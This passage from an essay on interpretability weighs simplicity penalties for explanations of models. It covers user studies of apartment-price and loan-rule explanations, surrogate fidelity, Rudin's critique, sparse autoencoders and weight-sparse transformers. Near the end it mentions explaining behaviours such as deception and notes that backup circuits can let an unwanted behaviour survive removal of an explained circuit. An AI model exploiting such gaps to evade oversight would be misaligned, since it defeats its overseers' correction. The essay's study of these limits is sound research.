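The researchers checked this in three ways. Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it, which tested whether they could simulate the model. They then gave their own estimate of the price, and its distance from the prediction showed how closely they followed the model. Finally, they priced apartments for which the formula gives absurd results. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's prediction was about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

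| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: two visible features against the other versions | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Following the model: two visible features against eight hidden ones | No difference (p = 0.50) | No difference (p = 0.63) | No difference (p = 0.38) | Not tested |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment: visible formula against hidden | Worse (p = 0.003) | Worse (p < 0.001) | No difference (p = 0.85) | Worse without a warning (p < 0.001), no difference with one (p = 0.996) |

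People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at simulating the model, with average errors about 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than those of the other participants (estimated from the test statistics, t(994) = 12.06 and t(594) = 10.41). In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen this formula with earlier apartments also made first guesses about new apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had learned the formula.

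Fewer features helped mainly when people could see the formula. The published analysis of variance implies that, in the first experiment, going from eight features to two reduced simulation error about four times as much with a visible formula as with a hidden one. In the second experiment, the reduction was about seven times as large. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at simulation than every other group, including those who saw no formula.

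### Better simulation without better decisions

Understanding the model did not make people use it more. In the first three experiments, people shown two features followed the model about as closely as people given a model with eight hidden features, with a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so the researchers could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

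The third experiment used another measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two versions either (p = 0.21).

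On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people with none, but worse ones than the model itself, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the model with two visible features a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

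Later analyses of the first two experiments do give some support to a feature-count penalty. Of the four versions, the one with eight visible features led to the least accurate price estimates (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the other results. They suggest that a long visible formula can make people's decisions worse, and that shortening it removes this harm but doesn't lead to better decisions than hiding the formula.

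Seeing the formula made it harder for people to catch the model's large mistake, and they stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. This difference disappeared in the third experiment, perhaps because participants had already priced every apartment themselves before using the model. That would have made them look at each apartment and given them their own number to start from.

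Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted participants from the apartment. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message that the apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message improved estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

They describe this as information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. If a formula with two features is enough to distract people from a third bathroom, counting features is a poor way to predict when overload begins. In the earlier experiments, the number of features also had no clear effect on whether people caught this mistake (p = 0.29 in the first and 0.045 in the second). A one-line warning helped more than removing six features, although under a counting penalty the warning would either make no difference or count as extra length.

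These results come from one type of model, one subject area and participants who were not property experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note that some people may have distrusted the two-feature model because they could see six other facts that it ignored.

### One cause or two

In a 2007 experiment, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described aliens with symptoms and asked participants what was wrong with them. Either one disease or two diseases together could explain all the symptoms. According to the summary in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), people generally favoured the single disease, but when they had information about probabilities, they chose the more probable explanation even if it was more complex.

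The simpler explanation is not always more probable. Suppose one alien in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and each of the other two diseases affects one in 20. If those two occur independently, one alien in 400 has both, so the pair is 2.5 times as probable as the single disease. Lombrozo's participants seem to have used simplicity in place of figures they did not have, which is reasonable if single causes are usually more common than combinations.

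Later work found preferences for more complex explanations. Johnson and others, as described by Blom and colleagues, proposed that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable before considering the evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Their participants leaned towards simple explanations more for physical systems than for social ones. Zemla and others collected real explanations from websites, including a forum where people ask for things to be explained in simple terms, and readers rated explanations higher when they were longer and named more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people were more satisfied with complex explanations, especially when the event was complex.

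Blom and colleagues tested this with explanations from a reasoning program that detects events such as illegal fishing. They measured complexity by the number of causes and used three rules to remove different types of information. The 123 members of the public and five industry experts generally preferred the more complex explanations, but did not want the low-level steps of formal logic. The need for background knowledge depended on the reader, since the experts did not need it. Readers rated explanations by how well the causes fitted together, so shortening an explanation by removing a cause could make it worse.

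### Are shorter rules more convincing?

People might judge a loan rule differently from a diagnosis. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) asked people to compare actual learned rules. They distinguish two things that "interpretable" tends to mean. A rule is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are inclined to accept it. The rule "The temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is comprehensible but not plausible.

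To test plausibility, the researchers produced 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. They chose subjects that people could understand but not judge with any certainty, and told participants not to check the facts. The 390 participants gave about 3,000 judgments on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one rule to strong preference for the other.

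The experiment found no preference for the shorter rules, and a weak preference for the longer ones in two of the four domains. The longer rules had more conditions. The experiment did not compare sets with different numbers of rules, so it bears on the penalty that some researchers add for conditions, but not directly on a penalty per rule.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the result with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a more general one that includes it. Preferring a longer rule isn't always a fallacy, because a rule with more conditions may be right more often in the cases it covers. But in most pairs outside the film domain, the two rules were nearly equally reliable, so people had little reason to find the longer one more convincing.

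Lage and colleagues cite two older studies that also favour more detail. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that people can judge larger models to be more understandable than smaller ones. In a qualitative study, Kulesza and others (2013) varied how truthful and how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were. Completeness was important for participants to form an accurate picture of how the system worked, so the added detail improved their understanding and not just their opinion of the explanation.

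### Liking an explanation and using it

The alien experiments seem to contradict this, because participants preferred shorter explanations. On a scale from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), each additional line raised the rating by 0.05, and each cognitive chunk raised it by about 0.2. Eight more lines would therefore add 0.4 points.

The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in the alien experiments had to work through the rules, and Lage and colleagues point out that finishing faster also meant a higher rate of pay. People who compared rules about mushrooms or read explanations on a website only had to say which they found better. If that is the reason, a clerk who applies the bank's rules all day will want a short list, while an applicant reading once about why they were refused may want a fuller account.

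Preference also does not reliably predict performance. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but scored lower on satisfaction and perceived simplicity. The experiment compared explanation styles, not lengths, so it does not show that people perform better with explanations they find complicated. But asking readers which explanation seems simplest may select the less useful one.

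Overly detailed explanations can also lead people to rely on a system too much. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and others (2015) of systems that advise doctors, in which such explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short or absent explanations had the opposite effects. Whether a shorter explanation is better therefore depends on how often the system is right.

### Implications for the threshold

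No experiment described here could locate a threshold. Lage and colleagues tested three lengths and fitted a straight line through the response times, which cannot show the length at which responses begin to slow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants were worse at simulating a visible formula with eight features than with two. The decline could have started anywhere from three features to eight, so the results are compatible with any value of c from 2 to 7.

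Setting c by a user study, as Rosenfeld suggests, would take many more lengths, perhaps every number of rules from one to fifteen.

The answer probably depends on which outcome the bank cares about. If it cares about correct use and its clerks have plenty of time, the 2019 results give no reason to penalize the first ten lines, though the 2018 results do. If it cares about speed, the data don't show that the first few lines add no time. If it cares about preference, the penalty may have the wrong shape entirely, because readers sometimes prefer the longer of two equally accurate explanations, and the penalty never ranks the longer one higher.

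### Implications for a constant charge

A constant penalty per rule approximates reading time fairly well when the rules are alike, but not when some of them introduce new concepts. In the 2019 experiments, a cognitive chunk took five to six times as long as an ordinary line. If λ = 0.005 is the right penalty for a line, the penalty for a new concept should be between 0.025 and 0.03. The penalty for repeating a condition across rules should be small or zero.

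The right size of the penalty is even less certain. The bank handles 10,000 applications a year, so if reading an extra rule takes one second per application, it takes clerks less than three hours a year. At the 3.8 seconds found in the earlier study, it takes about 10.6 hours. If a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, the extra reading costs between $140 and $530 a year. Under the bank's earlier assumptions, λ = 0.005 makes removing one rule worth $100,000 a year. Reading time alone would justify a λ of at most 0.00003.

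Mistakes could justify a much larger penalty per line, λ. If each extra line makes clerks misapply the rules in another 1.7% of cases, as the clinical results from 2018 suggest, and every such mistake leads to a wrong decision, λ should be 0.017. That applies only if the clerks make the decisions by hand. If a computer applies the rules and the clerks only read them, a misreading does not change who gets a loan, and λ should be closer to the value justified by the effort of reading alone.

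A penalty per feature has a similar weakness, because it ignores whether people can see how the model uses the features. Rosenfeld's formula deducts the same 0.03 for six extra features whether the model's own formula is visible or hidden. For the apartment models, those six features harmed people's ability to simulate the model four to seven times as much when its formula was visible.

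## Does the case for simplicity hold when the thing explained is a model?

One reason to penalize long explanations is that they take effort to read, and this holds whatever is being explained. The other two reasons, that shorter explanations are more likely to be true and that they predict better, come mostly from arguments about nature, which nobody can fully inspect or rerun at will. But an analyst explaining a bank's own neural network can read every number in it, run it on any customer application, real or invented, and switch off parts to see what changes.

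### Fitting a surrogate to unlimited queries

A program that learns to predict repayment needs past loans with known outcomes, and the bank has only so many. Fitting a surrogate requires only the network's outputs, and the bank can get more of these by running the network on more applications. The outputs also contain no noise if the network always gives the same output for the same application.

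Being able to query the network many times weakens the overfitting reason for a penalty. The learning guarantee for rule lists also applies to surrogates if we count disagreements with the network instead of wrong predictions. The penalty it justified for the bank's rule lists fell from about 0.007 per rule with 1,000 cases to 0.0007 with 100,000. With ten million queries, the limit on overfitting, ε, is only 0.0012 for a list of five rules and 0.0022 for a list of twenty, which would justify a penalty of about 0.00007 per rule, roughly one-seventieth of the 0.005 in Rosenfeld's example. If the network's twenty inputs were all yes-or-no questions, there would be only 1,048,576 different applications, and the bank could run every one of them and calculate any surrogate's fidelity exactly, with no risk of overfitting. An analyst who can make that many queries would therefore penalize length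 mainly for the reader's benefit.

Some rule-extraction programs rely on such queries. Vilone and Longo (2021) describe three in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*. REFNE and C4.5Rule-PANE create extra cases by picking a random value for each feature from its full range, then query the network for the outputs. REFNE's developers consider doubling the size of the training data sufficient. TREPAN builds a decision tree and generates new cases whenever too few reach a node, picking each feature's values about as often as they occur in the data.

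The weakness of this approach is that many invented cases are unrealistic. Choosing each feature separately can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The network will give an output for this applicant, but the bank will never meet one. The guarantee covers only cases of the kind that the analyst used for the queries, so good agreement on invented cases may hide poor agreement on real ones:

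disagreement on realistic cases ≤ disagreement on all generated cases / share of generated cases that are realistic

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on 2% of the generated applications, and only 10% of the generated applications are realistic. In the worst case, all the disagreements are on realistic applications, so the surrogate disagrees with the network on 20% of those. More queries of the same kind would not reveal this. TREPAN's sampling reduces the problem, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

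If the bank used only real applications, its data would be limited, but it would still have more than it has for predicting repayment, because it could include declined applicants and loans too recent to have an outcome. With 10,000 real applications, the guarantee implies a penalty of about 0.002 per rule, which is less than half of 0.005 but not negligible.

Overfitting also remains a risk when researchers try many explanations and keep the best. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what single weights do in small language models. For each weight, their program set it to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and kept the best of 100 descriptions of those places written by a larger language model. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, 12.0% of the sampled weights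 had a description that passed the test on the text used to write it, but only 5.0% had one that passed on new text. Being able to run the model as often as they liked did not prevent overfitting, but it made it easy to test the chosen descriptions on new text.

### Is the model itself simple?

A surrogate can be wrong because it is too short, even if it is fitted to unlimited realistic queries. If a network has learned to tell whether an odd number of ten switches are on, an unordered rule set needs 512 rules to describe the network in terms of the switches. A set of five rules will be wrong about many settings, and a penalty that favours the smaller set does not simplify the network.

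Rosenfeld's appeal to an orderly world gives little reason to prefer simple explanations of a network, because a network can be complicated even when the world is orderly. It may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, or it may compute something simple in a roundabout way. The case for simplicity depends instead on whether the way people build and train networks tends to produce simple ones.

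A very small example gives some reason to think the case for simplicity might hold for models. Take a single unit with one input x, which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The unit outputs "yes" if b + wx is above zero, and b and w start at random values from the same bell curve centred on zero. The unit can compute four functions: always "yes", always "no", copy the input, and reverse it. The input makes a difference only if w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in magnitude. The probability of this is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Three-quarters of the random settings therefore produce a function that ignores the input, although only two of the four functions do so.

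So this unit favours the functions with the shortest descriptions even before training. The example does not show how strong this bias is in a large network or how much of it survives training. It also concerns only outputs, and a network whose outputs follow a simple pattern may still have complex internal workings.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would be the same as the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any other explanation misdescribes the model somewhere. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong have no reason to trust any of them.

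Differences in output are the easier part of the problem, because the bank can find them by running both models on every application. The three rules with a fidelity of 0.92 would disagree with the network on about 800 of 10,000 applicants a year, and a clerk could withhold the explanation in each case. Comparing outputs would not reveal the cases where the rules agree with the network but for a different reason.

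Rudin's main example of this is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of one that doesn't. COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

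A feature-count penalty could make this mistake more likely. Suppose one surrogate uses only race, another uses age and criminal history, and both reproduce the scores equally well. The penalty favours the first because it uses one feature instead of two. If the program doesn't use race, the favoured explanation is false and amounts to an accusation of racial discrimination.

The other half of the dilemma, that a perfect explanation makes the model unnecessary, is most persuasive when a short model predicts as well as the long one. Rudin reports that a three-rule list from CORELS that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A court has little reason to explain COMPAS when it could use the list. But short models are not always as accurate. Rosenfeld imagines a company whose opaque program detects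 cancer with 99.5% accuracy, while the best transparent model reaches 95.5%. Replacing the program would cause 40 more errors per 1,000 scans.

Rosenfeld accepts Rudin's argument where an explanation has to show that a system is legal, ethical or safe. Elsewhere, he thinks lower-fidelity explanations may be acceptable, for example to help people work with a system whose decisions are not a matter of life and death. He intends his measure D, the difference in performance between the opaque model and the transparent one, to inform this choice. Equal performance does not make two models equivalent, though Rosenfeld treats a difference of zero as a sign that they are. Two models that are both 93% accurate could err on entirely different applicants and so disagree about 14% of them.

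A better reply to Rudin is to claim less about the model. Her argument assumes that the explanation describes what the model does with every input. The analyst could say only that the network declines everyone who has missed two or more payments. If that is true of all such applicants, the statement is correct and makes no claim about anyone else, in keeping with Sober's razor of silence. It also doesn't make the network unnecessary, because the bank still has to decide the remaining applications.

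Such a statement is useful for some questions but not others. An applicant with three missed payments can learn from it that lower debts would not have changed the decision, but a regulator cannot learn whether the network ever uses applicants' postcodes, because that is a question about all inputs. An analyst who uses partial explanations also has to report how many cases they cover. Otherwise, the analyst can reduce the penalty on rules by leaving out the difficult applicants.

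### Size against fidelity in practice

Vilone and Longo measured how much fidelity short explanations lose. They trained a neural network on each of 15 public datasets, had five programs extract rules from it, and graded the rules on eight measures, including number of rules, conditions per rule and fidelity. The table summarizes their published results:

| Program | Median number of rules | Average fidelity |
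|---|---|---|
| REFNE | 8,467 | 0.39 |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 2,885 | 0.87 |
| TREPAN | 3 | 0.70 |
| RxNCM | 2 | 0.41 |
| RxREN | 1 | 0.46 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 datasets, usually with hundreds or thousands of rules. REFNE had an even higher median rule count but the lowest average fidelity. Its developers limited each rule to three conditions because they thought people could not understand longer ones. Rules this short often could not separate the network's outputs, so the limit led to more rules and still left many cases uncovered. On the letter recognition data, REFNE's 538 rules covered only 0.15% of the cases.

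Vilone and Longo expected a trade-off between size and the other measures, but rejected the idea because the correlations were only moderate. Their standard was demanding, since they counted a correlation as strong only above 0.66. Combining the results of five programs is also a poor way to look for a trade-off, because a weak program can produce rules that are both numerous and inaccurate. An analyst needs to know how much fidelity the best explanation of each size can reach.

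The answer differs greatly between datasets. On a bank's marketing data, TREPAN's two rules agreed with the network on 97.0% of cases, and C4.5Rule-PANE's 1,079 rules on 98.5%. Few people would want the extra 1,077 rules. On the letters, TREPAN's four rules agreed with the network on 14.8% of cases, and C4.5Rule-PANE's 13,826 rules on 79.8%. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, TREPAN's rules score higher on both datasets. On the letters, that means choosing an explanation that contradicts the network 85% of the time. (A tree of intermediate size might have done better than either, but Vilone and Longo limited the size of TREPAN's trees to save computing time.)

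On the credit card default data, RxREN produced a real version of "approve everyone", a single rule that gave every client the same output. The rule matched the network on 92.5% of cases, as often as TREPAN's three rules, which used both outputs. It would score better under a penalty on rule count, even though it doesn't show how the network tells clients apart. The analyst could avoid such results by requiring a minimum fidelity for each output before comparing sizes.

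*CGXplain* shows that better search can produce a surrogate with fewer rules and higher fidelity to the network. On simulated telescope images, its surrogate averaged 7.4 rules and 91.5% fidelity, while an earlier program, ECLAIRE, averaged 392 rules and 87.4%. Someone who had tried only ECLAIRE might have concluded that the network was too complicated for a short explanation.

The method comes in two versions, and comparing them gives a rough price for fidelity. The first looks only at the network's outputs. The second starts from the same rules and adds others based on the network's inner layers if they raise fidelity:

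| Data | Outputs only | With inner layers | Fidelity gained per extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 3.6 rules, 91.1% | 5.1 rules, 92.4% | 0.009 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 4.2 rules, 93.7% | 5.9 rules, 94.7% | 0.006 |
| Telescope images | 5.0 rules, 90.4% | 7.4 rules, 91.5% | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 5.2 rules, 89.1% | 6.8 rules, 89.6% | 0.003 |

At λ = 0.005, the extra rules add more fidelity than the penalty subtracts on the first two datasets, slightly less on the third and much less on the fourth. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 3.6 percentage points on the tissue data. Still, a weight of 0.005 is at least the right order of magnitude for explanations this short. On the letters data, C4.5Rule-PANE's extra rules each added only about 0.00005 to fidelity, so the same weight excluded nearly all the available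 fidelity.

### Simplicity as a virtue of mechanistic explanations

Rule sets mostly describe which outputs a network gives, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how its internal parts produce them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask how these researchers should choose between competing explanations. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. Simplicity is one of the three they consider most important for this choice, along with fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

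They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits. Conciseness is its description length in bits. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Counts of rules and features measure parsimony, which they call "slippery" because it is often unclear what counts as one thing, and because a complicated thing counts the same as a simple one. They consider how to choose a suitable measure an open problem for the field.

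An explanation is hard to vary if small edits would make it worse. They express this with a score:

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. As with the Bayesian prior on rule lists, the penalty for an extra rule stays fixed, but the evidence for that rule can grow with the data. A short explanation that omits a real exception therefore loses its advantage if the analyst keeps querying the model.

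Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Swinburne for the claim that simplicity is evidence of truth, so the doubts about that claim also apply to their argument. But researchers could test the claim on models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention Tracr, a tool that translates a written program into the weights of a network, so its user knows in advance how the network works. Researchers could use several methods to explain many such networks and check whether the shorter explanations were correct more often.

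Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend compact proofs, where brevity has the more specific purpose of saving computation. A researcher uses an explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least some figure. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a vast amount of computation. A good explanation lets the researcher skip much of this work and still prove a figure close to the true one. A short but false explanation doesn't help, because the proof would fail or guarantee very little. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

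### Why the sparsest features may not be the shortest description

Ayonrinde had already compared parsimony with conciseness in earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a long list. Researchers usually want as few active features as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimizing the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. An upper limit on this number is approximately

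L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here L0 is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's value, and D is the number of features in the list. log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature. A longer list usually allows fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits.

They illustrate this with GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, using seven bits per value. A token is a word or part of a word:

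| Description of GPT-2's activations | Active numbers | Features in the list | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | – | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

(For the last row, the paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The last description has only one active feature, the lowest possible count, but it is longer than the typical autoencoder's. It also explains nothing, because it in effect gives every text its own name. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the autoencoder loses some information and the other two descriptions don't. On the other hand, the figures leave out the bits needed to send the list itself, which would be impossibly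 numerous in the last case.

A smaller example shows how a count can reward needless features. Suppose that 20% of tokens are in French and 20% are in legal texts. An autoencoder could have one feature for each property and activate both for French legal texts. Or it could have three features that are never active together: "French only", "legal only" and "French and legal". The three-feature version always has the lower count, because French legal texts activate one feature instead of two. The number of bits depends on how often the two properties occur together:

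| Tokens that are both French and legal | Version | Average active features | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (unrelated) | Two features | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 4% (unrelated) | Three features | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| 18% (closely related) | Two features | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 18% (closely related) | Three features | 0.22 | 0.96 |

When two properties such as "French" and "legal" are unrelated, a combined feature makes the description longer and tells a reader who knows both words nothing new. When the properties nearly always occur together, the combination is common enough to justify its own feature. Counting active features favours the combined feature in both cases.

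Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that reproduced the images equally well. Those with very few active features learned nearly whole digits, and those with many learned small fragments. The shortest description in bits used strokes, which several digits can share. The researchers looked at the features and judged strokes to be the most meaningful. They did not test whether other people understood strokes better, and images of digits are much simpler than the activations of a language model.

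### Making the model sparse

Researchers use an autoencoder to look for a short description of a network that has already been trained. They can also train the network so that a short description is more likely to be true of it, much as Rudin recommends for rules. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

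Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of network parts and the connections between them, that kept the error below a fixed level. The program froze all the other parts at their average values. Gao and colleagues used the number of connections in the circuit as their main measure of interpretability. The search resembles a hard cap in reverse, since it fixes the performance and minimizes the size.

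The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that had the same overall performance and did the tasks equally well. This is a reason not to infer a simple mechanism from simple behaviour. Choosing the right quotation mark is easy to describe, but ordinary training produced a much more complicated way of doing it.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits to check that people could understand them. One circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for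 the explanation than its brevity is, because a wrong explanation would probably not have led the researchers to predict such an odd failure.

The count of connections also depends on where the circuit ends. The bracket circuit has four connections in its simplest form, but 283 connections link its main parts to the rest of the network. The explanation covers what these parts do in the bracket task, but they may do other things in other tasks.

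Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones. They also warn that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". One of their suggestions is to explain only the model's behaviour on a narrow but important task, such as deception or refusing requests. This repeats the reply to Rudin that an explanation with a limited purpose can be short without being presented as a complete description.

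Later studies make the link between sparsity and simplicity less certain. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from an image-recognition network after training instead of keeping it sparse throughout. Removing 70% and 90% of the weights shrank the circuits for recognizing particular classes of image by factors of about 3 and 9. But the whole network shrank by about the same factors (3.3 and 10), so the circuits did not take up a smaller share of it. By another measure, the thinned-out network's circuits were slightly larger when compared at equal fidelity. Whether removing weights made the network simpler therefore depends on the measure used.

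Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models and two ordinary ones. Under their strictest test, a weight's description had to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text. In the sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the ordinary ones. Sparse training helped, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no short description that passed, so a network with few connections can contain many that nobody can explain briefly.

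### When equally good explanations disagree

Sometimes several explanations are about equally short and equally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams studied the same model on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations appeared valid. A single program can also produce different explanations of the same model. When Hemker, Shams and Jamnik ran ECLAIRE repeatedly on one network with different random starting points, it returned different sets of rules. Their own program, *CGXplain*, returned the same set each time. This consistency spares users some confusion, but a program can return the same rules every time even if its selection of them is arbitrary.

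Such ties resemble the Rashomon sets of equally accurate models, except that here the bank can check the network's output. Suppose surrogates X and Y each have three rules and agree with the network on 920 of the same 1,000 applications. They could still disagree with each other on as many as 160. The only outputs are "approve" and "decline", so exactly one surrogate matches the network in each disagreement, and because their fidelity is equal, each matches it in about half of them. The analyst can look at which kinds of applicant each surrogate gets right, and may be able to combine the two into a longer explanation that is more faithful than either.

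The analyst can also check which features the network uses. Suppose X relies on the ratio of debt to income and Y relies on monthly repayments. The two features rise and fall together in nearly all applications, so real data will hardly ever show which explanation is right. The analyst has to change one feature while keeping the other fixed, which means inventing applicants with large debts and tiny repayments. Such unrealistic cases make fidelity figures less trustworthy, but here they are the only way to tell the explanations apart. If the network's outputs change with the debt ratio and never with repayments, X identifies the right feature, while Y only summarizes the network's predictions.

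The network may also use both, with one as a backup for the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found signs of this in a small language model, after looking for the neurons responsible for the model's next word in each of 16 short texts. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for that word in 14 of the 16 texts. Removing the circuit should then have made the word much less likely, but it reduced the probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons could do the same job.

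A small circuit of this kind is enough to produce the word, but it does not fully explain why the model chooses that word. A full explanation would have to include the backup, which would make it longer but no better at reproducing the output. A size penalty combined with a fidelity measure based only on outputs will therefore always favour leaving the backup out. Someone who relied on the shorter explanation to switch off an unwanted behaviour could remove every part it included and find that the behaviour continued.
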